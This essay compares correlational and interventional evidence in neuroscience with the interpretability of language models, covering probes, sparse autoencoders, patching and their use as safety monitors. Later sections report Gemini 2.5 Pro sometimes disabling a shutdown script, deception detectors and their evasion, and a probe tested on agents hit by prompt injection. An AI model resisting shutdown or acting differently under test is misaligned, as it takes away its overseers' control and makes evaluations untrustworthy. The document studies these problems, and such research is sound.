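# Correlational and interventional evidence in neuroscience, and what it implies for interpreting AI models

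## Observing a network and intervening on it

Neuroscientists study the brain by recording its activity without altering it, usually with a scanner, and by observing what happens when something changes part of it, such as a stroke, surgery, an electrode or a magnetic pulse. Recording gives maps of which regions are active during a task and which regions' activity rises and falls together. Intervening shows how a region affects the rest of the brain and behaviour.

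Recording brain activity is harmless, so researchers can do it on thousands of healthy volunteers, but they don't damage healthy brains to check the maps they make from those recordings. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (2023) notes that imaging studies have far outnumbered lesion studies over the past few decades. People who study AI language models can likewise read the numbers inside a model or change them. In both fields, it matters how well the maps predict the effects of interventions.

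### Recording a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the method behind most of these maps, measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, and within about two seconds the local vessels deliver far more blood than the neurons need. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in blood flow at 30–50% and the increase in oxygen consumption at only 10–15%. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen distorts the scanner's magnetic field and weakens the signal. The extra blood flushes this haemoglobin away, so the image brightens slightly where neurons were active. This brightening, called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, is typically 0.6–0.8% of the baseline intensity. It peaks four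 to six seconds after the neurons fire and takes 12 to 20 seconds to settle. The scanner records it separately for each voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres wide.

The BOLD signal in fMRI reflects blood oxygenation, which is an imperfect proxy for neural activity, so a brain map can contain errors even before anyone uses it to infer causes. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 healthy people during arithmetic and memory tasks and estimated their oxygen consumption separately. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction. The oxygen estimates come from a model applied to several kinds of MRI scan, so the exact share may well change. But *Simultaneous single-cell calcium imaging of neuronal population activity and brain-wide BOLD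 fMRI* (2026) reports something similar from direct recordings in awake mice, where the activity of neurons close to blood vessels was often negatively related to the local BOLD signal.

To map task activation, researchers have a person alternate between, say, 30 seconds of finger-tapping and 30 seconds of rest. They then fit a regression for each voxel, $Y = X\beta + \epsilon$, where $Y$ is the voxel's signal over time, $X$ contains the signal expected from a voxel that followed the task (along with nuisances such as head movement), and $\epsilon$ is noise. A voxel whose task $\beta$ is reliably above zero counts as active. With tens of thousands of voxels, some would pass by chance, so researchers use a stricter threshold. The map shows only differences between tapping and rest, so a region that is equally active during both won't appear on it.

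A resting-state map needs no task. The person lies still, and researchers look at fluctuations slower than about one cycle every ten seconds. They take the signals of two regions, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and compute Pearson's correlation:

$$r_{AB} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

The correlation $r$ between the signals from two brain regions is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect negative one. Neuroscientists call this correlation the functional connectivity of the two regions. To map it, they pick a "seed" region and compute $r$ between the seed and every voxel in the brain. A seed in the left motor cortex, for example, reliably correlates with the right motor cortex. Regions that correlate strongly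 with one another make up a resting-state network. Averaging the correlations over many healthy people gives a normative connectome, which lesion network mapping applies to patients with brain damage who never had a functional connectivity scan.

An activation map relates regions to a task, while a resting-state map relates regions to each other and includes no behavioural data. The two still often look alike. Koc and colleagues point out that the motor network at rest closely resembles the map from finger-tapping.

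Two brain regions can show functional connectivity without being physically connected. Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*, describe functional connectivity as a statistical construct with no straightforward ground truth. They computed it in 239 ways for 326 healthy young adults and compared the results with scans of the brain's physical fibres. The share of variance that the two kinds of map had in common (R²) ranged from 0 to 0.25, depending on the formula. Pearson's formula misses nonlinear relations, though this seems not to matter much. Jin, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Is Pearson’s correlation coefficient enough for functional connectivity in fMRI?*, compared it with a measure that also detects nonlinear relations, and the two agreed closely (a correlation of 0.83 between them in individual scans). Pearson's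 formula is adequate for describing which regions' activity moves together, but neither it nor a more complex measure of association shows which regions drive which.

### Changing a brain

The oldest evidence comes from brain damage. Stephan, Fink and Marshall (2007), in *Mechanisms of hemispheric specialization*, credit the nineteenth-century physician Paul Broca with convincing neurologists that damage to a fold of the left frontal lobe, but not the right, takes away articulate speech. Strokes, wounds and operations still supply most human lesions. If a behaviour fails after a region is destroyed, researchers infer that the region was necessary for it. They trust this inference more when they find a double dissociation, which *Methods matter*, a 2018 primer on animal techniques, describes as damage to one area impairing function A but not B, while damage to another impairs B but not A.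 However, *The return of the lesion* points out that a lesion can be sufficient to impair a process without being necessary, since damage elsewhere may cause the same impairment.

Electrodes allow more controlled interventions. During some brain operations, the patient stays awake and names pictures while the surgeon passes a current into the exposed cortex. If the patient falters, the surgeon tries to spare that spot. By long convention, a spot where stimulation causes no errors counts as uninvolved in the task. *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery* (2026) undermines this convention by showing that stimulation also changed how quickly patients gave correct answers, depending on when the current started and stopped. Counting only errors therefore misses some involvement. Surgeons can also leave electrodes in place for years, as they do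 in deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) needs no surgery. A coil at the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse, which induces an electric current in the cortex beneath it. One pulse over the motor cortex can make a thumb twitch. Long trains of pulses can change the tissue's excitability for some time afterwards, and doctors use them to treat depression. The pulse acts directly only on tissue near the skull, so any effect on deep structures has to travel there through the brain's connections.

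Researchers can intervene much more precisely in animals. In optogenetics, they give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use light from an implanted fibre to switch those neurons off within milliseconds. In chemogenetics, the added gene makes a receptor that responds to a particular drug, and the silencing lasts for hours. Researchers can also inject a drug that quiets all the neurons around the tip of a needle. These effects are all reversible, so each animal can serve as its own control, which a stroke patient rarely can.

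### Reading and changing a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand, called activations. Anyone with the model's files can record every activation exactly and rerun the same input as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

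A probe is the simplest way to read activations. Researchers run, say, a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones through the model and save the activations $h$ from one layer. They then train a classifier that outputs a probability of truth, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. If the classifier labels new statements accurately, then $h$ contains information about truth, or about something correlated with truth in those statements.

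A probe finds only the property that its maker chose. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start without labels. An SAE rewrites $h$ as a much longer list of features $f$ and then rebuilds $h$ from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ plus a penalty, commonly proportional to the sum of the features, so that only a few features are active at a time. People then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

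Both methods are observational, like a scan. Interventions change the network's activations. In ablation, the researcher sets some activations to zero, or to their average, and checks how the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the model now answers Paris instead of Rome. Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction might be the average difference between activations on polite and on rude text.

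*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that an outsider can decode from a system and information that the system uses. This distinction applies to both brains and models. A successful probe shows only that the information is decodable. The paper also warns that an SAE gives one of many possible ways of splitting up the activations, and that patching results can vary with how the experimenter alters the input and scores the output.

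### Two small networks

Two toy examples show how observing a network and intervening on it can give different results. Both use a convention from *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020), in which each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes plus some noise. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving all the other equations unchanged.

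In the first network a hidden region $Z$ drives two recorded regions:

$$A = Z + e_A, \qquad B = Z + e_B$$

$Z$ and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. $A$ and $B$ each have variance 2, and their covariance is the variance of $Z$, which is 1. Their correlation is therefore $1/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2) = 0.5$, and they would look connected on a resting-state map. If an experimenter sets $A$ to 2, $B$ still averages 0, because the equation for $B$ doesn't contain $A$. Someone who only observed $A$ at 2 should guess 1 for $B$, because a high $A$ suggests a high $Z$.

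The recordings don't reveal which situation one is in. Suppose instead that $A$ is pure noise with variance 2, and that $B = A/2$ plus noise of variance 1.5. The variances and the correlation are the same as before, and if all the noise follows a bell curve, every other statistic of $A$ and $B$ is unchanged too. But setting $A$ to 2 in this network raises $B$ to 1 on average. Weichwald and Peters call such models observationally equivalent, and more recordings of $A$ and $B$ will never distinguish them.

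If $Z$ were also recorded, one could subtract from $A$ and $B$ whatever $Z$ predicts and correlate the remainders. This is called partial correlation, and here it would give zero. Peterson, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*, recommend a version of this for fMRI, citing evidence that common drivers have produced thousands of false connections in many studies. Plain partial correlation gives unstable results across scans of the same person, but they found that adding a penalty on complexity largely fixes this.

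This correction still requires $Z$ to be among the recorded regions. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, think that in the brain it almost never will be, since a few hundred recorded neurons are a tiny fraction of the total and each voxel combines signals from a great many. An unrecorded common cause can even give a correlation the opposite sign from the causal effect. In their example, neuron A excites neuron B, but one state of attention raises A's activity and lowers B's while another does the opposite, so the two correlate negatively over the whole recording. They conclude that causal inference from such data should be impossible. That seems right if "inference" means a guarantee, but only experiments can settle whether correlations predict the effects of interventions reasonably well in real brains.

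The second network has no hidden driver. $A$ is noise with variance 1, and

$$C = -A + e_C, \qquad B = A + C + e_B$$

again with unit noise. $A$ pushes $B$ up directly and pulls it down by way of $C$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $B = e_C + e_B$. $A$ has dropped out, and the correlation between $A$ and $B$ is exactly 0. Now silence $C$ by fixing it at 0. Then $B = A + e_B$, and the correlation jumps to $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71.

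Changing $A$ alone wouldn't have exposed the link. Set $A$ to 2 and $C$ drops by 2 on average, so $B$ stays where it was. In a sense, then, the map was right: it showed no relation between $A$ and $B$, and $B$ indeed ignores $A$ for as long as $C$ is working. It was wrong about the wiring, and that starts to matter once anything happens to $C$. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) observes that lesion studies, old and new, have mostly disturbed one element at a time, and an experimenter who did that here would have cleared $A$ of any role. Silencing $C$ and watching only $B$ would be no better, since $B$ has mean 0 and variance 2 both before and after. One has to silence $C$ and look at $A$ and $B$ together. (Recording all three would also have done it. The partial correlation of $A$ and $B$ given $C$ is about 0.58.)

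Methods that infer causes from correlations usually assume that exact cancellation, which seems improbable, doesn't occur. A good thermostat comes close to producing it. Cold weather cools the rooms of a house but also turns on the heating, so the indoor temperature barely follows the weather until the boiler fails. Brains keep many quantities steady in a similar way, and when a brain or a model compensates for damage, the compensation can hide a part's contribution, just as $C$ does here.

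### Three kinds of prediction

Correlation is enough for some purposes, such as spotting early Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, an example Weichwald and Peters give. But choosing where to stimulate a brain to slow the disease is a causal question. People also use observational maps to try to answer quite different kinds of causal questions.

One prediction the map makes is where a disturbance will spread. Researchers test it by stimulating or silencing a region, recording the response everywhere else, and comparing the pattern with the map. In a language model, they can ablate a component and see which later activations change. The map of the first toy network fails this test because it predicts that a disturbance to $A$ will spread to $B$, and it doesn't.

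A map can also be tested on whether it predicts changes in behaviour, such as which stroke patients will lose their speech. The usual score is the variance explained (R²) across patients whose results weren't used to make the map. A map that predicts how a disturbance spreads may still predict behaviour poorly, because a disturbance can reach half the brain without affecting performance, while a small lesion in the wrong place can end speech. The equivalent test for an AI model is whether its answers change when someone removes what a probe reads.

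A doctor who has decided to use TMS still needs to know which spot will help most. The map only has to rank the spots correctly to guide that choice, even if it explains little of the difference between patients. It might also correctly predict that stimulation helps but be useless for choosing where to stimulate. The cleanest test is to randomly assign patients to stimulation at the spot the map favours or at another spot, then compare their outcomes.

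In the first toy network, suppose the map does include $Z$ and someone wants to raise $B$. $Z$ correlates with $B$ at 0.71 and $A$ correlates with $B$ at only 0.5, so choosing the strongest correlation picks $Z$, which works, even though the map is wrong about $A$. This result depends on measuring both regions equally well. If the scanner adds noise of variance 3 to its reading of $Z$, the correlation between $Z$ and $B$ falls to 0.35, and the strongest correlation now picks $A$, which doesn't work. Real scanners also measure some regions less well than others. Koc and colleagues describe how air in the sinuses and ear canals wipes out the signal in parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and in the lower temporal lobes.

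## Four views of what observation can establish

Researchers in both fields agree that a map can mislead in the way the toy networks show, but they disagree about how often real maps do so and how much it matters for a given purpose. Four positions recur in their writing, and several researchers hold more than one.

### An alarm needs only a reliable correlate

Much of the case for using probes to catch a model's harmful behaviour is that they need only a signal that accompanies the behaviour, whether or not the model uses that signal. Smoke alarms work in a similar way. They react to particles in the air and can't sense the faulty wiring behind a fire. Burnt toast sets them off too, but smoke usually accompanies fire, and the alarms are cheap enough to leave running in every room.

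*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. Checking every request with a second language model might double the cost of answering, whereas a probe uses activations that Gemini computes anyway. The best probes did about as well as prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to a language model gave an even lower error rate, though the error bars are wide. Google now runs probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends the same arrangement for conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user, and leaves open whether using activations has any advantage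 besides lower cost.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a short proof that, in principle, a model's activations add no information about its behaviour for someone who already has its full input. Let $O$ be everything that went into the model, $A$ the activations and $Y$ the behaviour to predict. The activations are a fixed function of the input, $A = f(O)$, so $I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$. An accurate probe therefore does not prove that the model has a hidden intention. But the proof assumes an ideal observer with unlimited computing power, and a real monitor may easily read off the activations something it would never work out from the text.

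Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned this attitude into a research policy in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025). The team recommends that researchers pick a measurable task that stands in for their real goal, try the simplest methods first and keep whatever works. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it judged by how closely they reconstructed the activations. It learned far more by testing the prediction that probes built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. They mostly didn't, and the team cut back its SAE work.

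The same post warns that a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss real strategic deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers lack an easy way to produce strategic deception to test a detector on, since a model that lies on request may simply be following instructions. Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar inputs in easier domains. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. They largely fixed this with new designs, but made little progress against attackers who adapt to the probe.

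A probe whose scores correlate well with a behavior can still work poorly as an alarm. Gao tested a probe on an AI agent that had just read a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, to predict whether the agent would carry it out. The probe ranked a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time. But an alarm needs a threshold, and at the one chosen in advance to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and treats the result as provisional. False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one in ten steps is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

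Even a perfect alarm would not explain the behaviour it detects. Nanda's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes Gemini disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it not to resist. Detecting this took no interpretability. To find out why it happened, they read Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they rewrote the prompt so that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. An alarm would not have distinguished confusion from a drive for self-preservation, which needs a different remedy. The gap between detecting behaviour and explaining it may be wider for deception. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* points out that "deception" describes an intention, while interpretability describes algorithms,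 and that researchers first need to work out how the two relate.

### A few known lesions can anchor a map

Michael Fox, Shan Siddiqi and their colleagues in Boston want to know where to treat, which requires more from observational maps than raising an alarm does. They get their causal information from brain damage and stimulation, and use the maps to relate the cases to one another.

Patients with the same symptom often have damage in places that don't overlap. Amnesia, for instance, can follow damage outside the hippocampus. Lesion network mapping assumes that such lesions disrupt different parts of one network. Researchers outline each lesion and use a normative connectome to find which regions correlate with its location. Then they search for regions that correlate with the lesions that caused the symptom but not with the lesions that didn't. Every lesion has some correlation with every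 voxel, so they can compare patients whose damage never overlaps.

*The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, which Fox co-wrote, describes eleven lesions that happened to relieve tremor. They lay in different parts of the brain, but all belonged to one network with its hub in the ventral intermediate nucleus of the thalamus, which surgeons already destroy or stimulate to treat tremor. Combining the lesions with a map made from healthy volunteers therefore identified a known treatment target. In *Mapping Lesion-Related Epilepsy to a Human Brain Network*, the lesions that caused epilepsy were just as scattered, but they shared a pattern of functional connectivity to the basal ganglia and cerebellum. The deep brain stimulation sites associated with better seizure control connected to the same network.

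These results are encouraging, though in the tremor case the answer was already known. Finding a previously unknown target, and then showing in a trial that it works, would be much stronger evidence. The same method has produced a candidate network for addiction, based on smokers who lost the habit after brain damage. As of 2023, nobody had shown that treating the refined targets gives better results.

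Anchoring doesn't remove every false lead either. Siddiqi, Fox and colleagues caution that the hub defines the network but needn't cause the symptom. In the toy network with the hidden driver, for example, a search for regions connected to the effective site $Z$ would turn up $A$, which has no effect on $B$. *The return of the lesion* adds that the place where damage causes a symptom may be the wrong place to treat it. If the lost function is beyond repair, treatment may have to work through regions that can compensate.

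### Only an intervention shows that information is used

Fox and Siddiqi also hold a stricter view of imaging on its own. In a 2022 review with Konrad Kording and Josef Parvizi, they describe a "causality gap" between what brain scans show and what doctors need to know to choose a treatment target. A region that stands out in a scan may be causing the symptom, compensating for it or merely accompanying it, so stimulating it could help, do harm or have no effect. They note that tuberculosis rates correlate with malaria rates and with fever, which might wrongly suggest treating tuberculosis with malaria drugs or fever reducers. Task scans have the further problem that the researcher changes the behaviour and watches the brain, while the causal question requires the reverse.

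They don't sort methods into causal and non-causal, though. They place them on a continuum according to how many of seven criteria each method can meet, most of which come from the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill:

- The change comes before the effect.
- Some comparison shows what would have happened without the change.
- Different sites produce different effects.
- A larger change produces a larger effect.
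- The researcher controls the change.
- The effect reverses when the change ends (this counts for half a point, the others for one each).
- Other methods give matching results.

A resting-state scan scores 0 and a task scan scores 2. Targeted stimulation scores 5½, and only a combination of several causal methods scores the full 6½. The weights are a convention, and the scores apply to well-run studies, so a careless stimulation experiment could easily be worth less than 5½.

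*Claim causality with clarity*, a 2023 commentary, discusses these criteria and adds that neuroscientists mean different things by "cause". Some mean an event that produces another, and others mean a factor on which an event depends. In the toy network with cancelling routes, $A$ is a cause of $B$ in the first sense, but not in the second sense while $C$ is working.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal in language models as an example. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer and $y$ whether the model refuses a request. A successful probe shows only that $h$ predicts refusal, or $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, which could be because an earlier layer influences both. To test whether $h$ affects refusal, researchers have to set it to some value $\tilde h$ and compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the usual refusal rate.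 A difference shows only that changing this layer changes refusal on average for the prompts tested. It is harder to determine which change would have stopped a particular jailbreak, because researchers also have to decide what else to hold fixed.

Joshi and colleagues also answer the pragmatists, arguing that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the same task and fail at the real one. Otherwise, a probe might have learned the wrong thing, and the benchmark wouldn't reveal it. This objection seems weak for cyberattack requests, where Google can collect long prompts, short prompts and known jailbreaks and measure how the probe does on each. It is much stronger for strategic deception, where nobody can sample the cases that matter.

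Hu and colleagues make the argument from the history of neuroscience. Researchers who found single neurons that responded to faces first took those neurons to be the explanation of how the brain represents objects. Over the following decades, they had to ask what whole populations of neurons encode, whether later regions read it out, and how the regions interact. Hu and colleagues think interpretability has been repeating this history, and they propose that its researchers keep the following questions apart:

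- How far does the result depend on the way it was measured?
- Is the neuron, feature or circuit under study the right unit at all?
- Does the system use the information found there?
- What operation does the component perform?
- How do the components depend on one another?
- What stays the same across tasks, or when someone trains the network again?

Vision research shows why researchers need to test separately whether the brain uses the information they can decode from it. They can decode an object's category from activity across much of a person's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. A single intervention rarely answers the later questions. Neurons in both halves of a mouse's motor cortex become active before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly after the silencing ended.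 When they silenced both halves, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the waiting period. Researchers needed both experiments to show that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

### Interventions rest on assumptions too

If those experimenters had stopped after silencing one half, they could have concluded that the plan didn't depend on the motor cortex at all. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, worry about this kind of mistake in AI research. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." If patching some components changes a model's answer, that validates the claim that the patch has an effect. To identify those components as *the* mechanism, the researcher must also assume that they include every route to the behaviour, that the patch didn't activate a normally inactive route,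 and that the score measures the behaviour of interest.

These assumptions do fail. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov, Nanda and two others in which patching along an apparently correct direction changed the output as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it. (Nanda also co-wrote the Gemini probe paper, which is consistent with this result because a monitoring probe doesn't depend on any claim about mechanisms.) SAEs rest on a separate assumption, that they recover the model's real features. When other researchers compared SAEs of two sizes trained on the same model, about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one.

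Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found no section on identifying assumptions in any of them. Eight wholly or partly treated a good validation score as if it established the causal claim. The sample is small and hand-picked. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they were unlikely to find one even if it existed. Lin and Liu's proposal, which doesn't depend on these counts, is that authors should declare whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it, list the assumptions, test them in some way, and explain what would change if they failed. Econometricians already work this way. Lin and Liu concede the risk that authors will paste in boilerplate.

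A stated assumption can still be false, so others want to test the methods on systems whose workings are known. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found voxels that seemed to respond. They had deliberately left out the correction for testing thousands of voxels at once. The AI version uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. A probe on its activations could still partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones, presumably because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives.

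The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and check whether the trained network does better. This can take little compute. If the trained network beats all of 20 copies, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Causal methods need this check too, because they have also produced explanations for random networks. The paper attributes much of the trouble to overdetermination, where several routes are each enough to produce a behaviour. Removing one route may then leave the behaviour unchanged, and several incompatible explanations can all pass the usual tests. The paper shares the pragmatists' view that explanations should be useful, but notes that a benchmark without a randomised comparison can still yield spurious explanations. Kording had already tested neuroscience's standard methods in a similar way, by applying them to a microprocessor, whose workings engineers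 know completely.

### Where the views part

Experiments can settle much of this disagreement. If correlations between regions predict where a disturbance will spread, even an unanchored map contains much causal information, and Mehler and Kording's warning matters less in practice than in theory. Fox and colleagues' view also depends on connectivity predicting which stimulation sites will help patients and which deficits will follow from particular damage.

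Task maps show which regions are active during a task, but not whether those regions are necessary for it. If most of them are, intervening every time takes a lot of work for little benefit. But if many aren't, even an accurate scan or probe can be a poor guide to what removing a brain region or model component would do.

All of these comparisons score the maps against lesions, silencing and stimulation, so they are only as reliable as those interventions. If a brain compensates within days, or a stimulating current spreads beyond its target, a mismatch might come from the intervention rather than from an error in the map.

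It is also unclear how much of the answer applies to language models. Maps of a model should be more trustworthy than maps of a brain, because researchers have complete access to the model's activations. But a model being audited for deception may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that a neurologist mapping tremor doesn't have.

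## Does correlated activity predict how a disturbance spreads?

A functional connectivity map should predict how a disturbance spreads better than it predicts behaviour, because the map and the spread both concern the activity of one region relative to another. In practice, strong correlations predict fairly well which nearby regions a disturbance will reach. They predict distant effects poorly, and predict even less well whether activity or connectivity will go up or down.

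### Single pulses in patients with epilepsy

When drugs fail to control someone's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in or on the brain to find where the seizures start. Researchers can send a brief pulse of current between two neighbouring electrode contacts and record at all the others. They repeat the pulse ten times or more and average the recordings, so activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out. This average is called an evoked potential. *Mapping the Epileptogenic Brain Using Low-Frequency Stimulation* (Tomlinson, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) describes a first wave 10 to 50 milliseconds after the pulse, from signals that have probably crossed only one or a few synapses. A slower wave, lasting up to 350 milliseconds, combines signals that took longer routes or looped through deep structures with the inhibition that follows excitation.

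Hebbink, van Blooijs and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Evoked and Non-evoked Functional Networks*, compared evoked potentials in six patients with correlations from 20 minutes of recording just before the stimulation. In one patient with 56 electrodes, a pulse at one electrode evoked a response at the other in 128 of the 134 strongly correlated pairs (96%), compared with 566 of all 1,540 pairs (37%). Strong correlations therefore identified fewer than a quarter of the pairs with a response, mostly immediate neighbours. Lowering the threshold for a strong correlation helped only somewhat. Across the six patients, a threshold that included 5% of the pairs without a response identified only 20–45% of the pairs with one.

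A strong correlation is therefore good evidence that a pulse will spread, but we can't reliably rule out spread when the correlation is weak. One reason could be that the effects of different routes cancel out, as in the second toy network. A more ordinary reason is probably that a pulse of several milliamps drives connections that the brain was hardly using at the time.

Crocker, Ostrowski and colleagues (2021), in *Local and distant responses to single pulse electrical stimulation*, stimulated 104 sites in 11 patients, and 53 of the sites produced a clear response somewhere. For each site, they correlated the size of the response at every other electrode with that electrode's resting correlation with the site. The average result was 0.50, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.25. Eight of the patients also had diffusion MRI, which estimates the course of the brain's white-matter fibres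 from the movement of water along them. The fibre estimates matched the evoked responses better, with a correlation of 0.68.

Distance accounts for much of this agreement. Regions close together tend to have more fibres between them, stronger correlations and larger evoked responses. Crocker and colleagues corrected for this with a partial correlation. If $x$ is the evoked response, $y$ the resting measure and $d$ the closeness of the two electrodes (one over the squared distance), then

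$$r_{xy\cdot d} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xd}\,r_{yd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xd}^2)(1-r_{yd}^2)}}$$

If $x$ and $y$ each correlate with closeness at 0.6 and with each other at 0.5, the corrected value is 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22. In the patients, the correction lowered the scores substantially, and the fibre estimates no longer did significantly better than resting correlation, though both still did better than chance.

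However, resting correlation matched the responses best within 3 cm of the stimulated site, while the fibre estimates matched them best beyond 3 cm. Some of the short-range match may arise only because current spreads passively through tissue and neighbouring electrodes partly record the same signal, both at rest and after a pulse. Neighbouring regions are also often directly connected. Two distant regions can correlate because of a common driver or a chain of relays, and a pulse at one of them may fade before it reaches the other. Fibre estimates are weaker at short range because they need fairly large target areas, which overlap when the electrodes are close together.

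Correlation also has no direction, whereas stimulating A often evokes a response in B even when stimulating B evokes none in A. Granger causality is a popular way to try to infer direction from recordings alone, by checking whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another. Crocker and colleagues found that it matched the evoked responses less well than plain correlation did, with no significant difference between computing it from the stimulated site outwards (0.38) and in reverse (0.34). The stimulation method may partly explain this, because current can excite a fibre midway and send signals in both directions.

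### What patients notice

Crocker and colleagues kept their pulses too weak for patients to notice. Neurologists also use trains of about 50 pulses a second, which can make a patient see flashes, smell something or move a hand. In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (2020), Kieran Fox, Baek and colleagues mapped ten years of such reports from 67 patients at Stanford. (Michael Fox, who works on lesion maps, is a different researcher.) They assigned each of 1,537 sites to one of seven resting-state networks, using an atlas made from other people's scans. They called a site silent only if the patient reported nothing even after the neurologist raised the current. The neurologist also pretended to stimulate 116 times, and patients reported an effect 11 of those times.

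| Network | Sites | Share with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor (touch and movement) | 291 | 55% |
| Visual | 182 | 52% |
| Salience | 210 | 50% |
| Dorsal attention | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic | 195 | 24% |
| Default (mind-wandering and memory) | 419 | 21% |

These rates vary with a network's position on an axis that other researchers had computed from resting-state scans alone. The axis runs from regions that handle a single sense or movement to regions that combine many kinds of information. The correlation between a network's position and its share of silent sites was 0.96.

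That figure describes seven network averages, and the counts in the table imply a much weaker prediction for any single electrode. A site's network accounts for only about 9% of the variance in whether stimulation there has an effect. Guessing "silent" for every site would be right 63% of the time, and guessing the more common outcome in each network would be right 65% of the time. Averaging over dozens or hundreds of sites removes most of the differences between electrodes, such as exact position and the patient's anatomy, and leaves what the sites in a network have in common. A surgeon predicting the effect of one electrode in one patient can't average out those differences.

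The map was better at predicting the kind of effect, at least in sensory and motor regions. About 87% of the effects in the visual network were visual, and 89% of those in the somatomotor network were sensations or movements. Effects in the default and limbic networks were rarer and much more varied, and included emotions and memories.

Kieran Fox and colleagues think the organisation of the tissue explains this difference. In visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, so a current that excites half a million of them at once produces something like a normal signal, which later regions then amplify. Neurons in the default network respond to complicated combinations of things, and neighbouring neurons may respond to different combinations, so exciting a patch of them probably produces a signal unlike any the brain ordinarily uses. These regions also have many long-distance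 connections, and the disturbance may weaken quickly as it spreads through them. The difference doesn't seem to arise because the default network needs more current, since the threshold for producing an effect had no relation to how often effects occurred (a correlation of 0.01 across the seven networks). A silent site can still pass on a disturbance that the patient doesn't notice.

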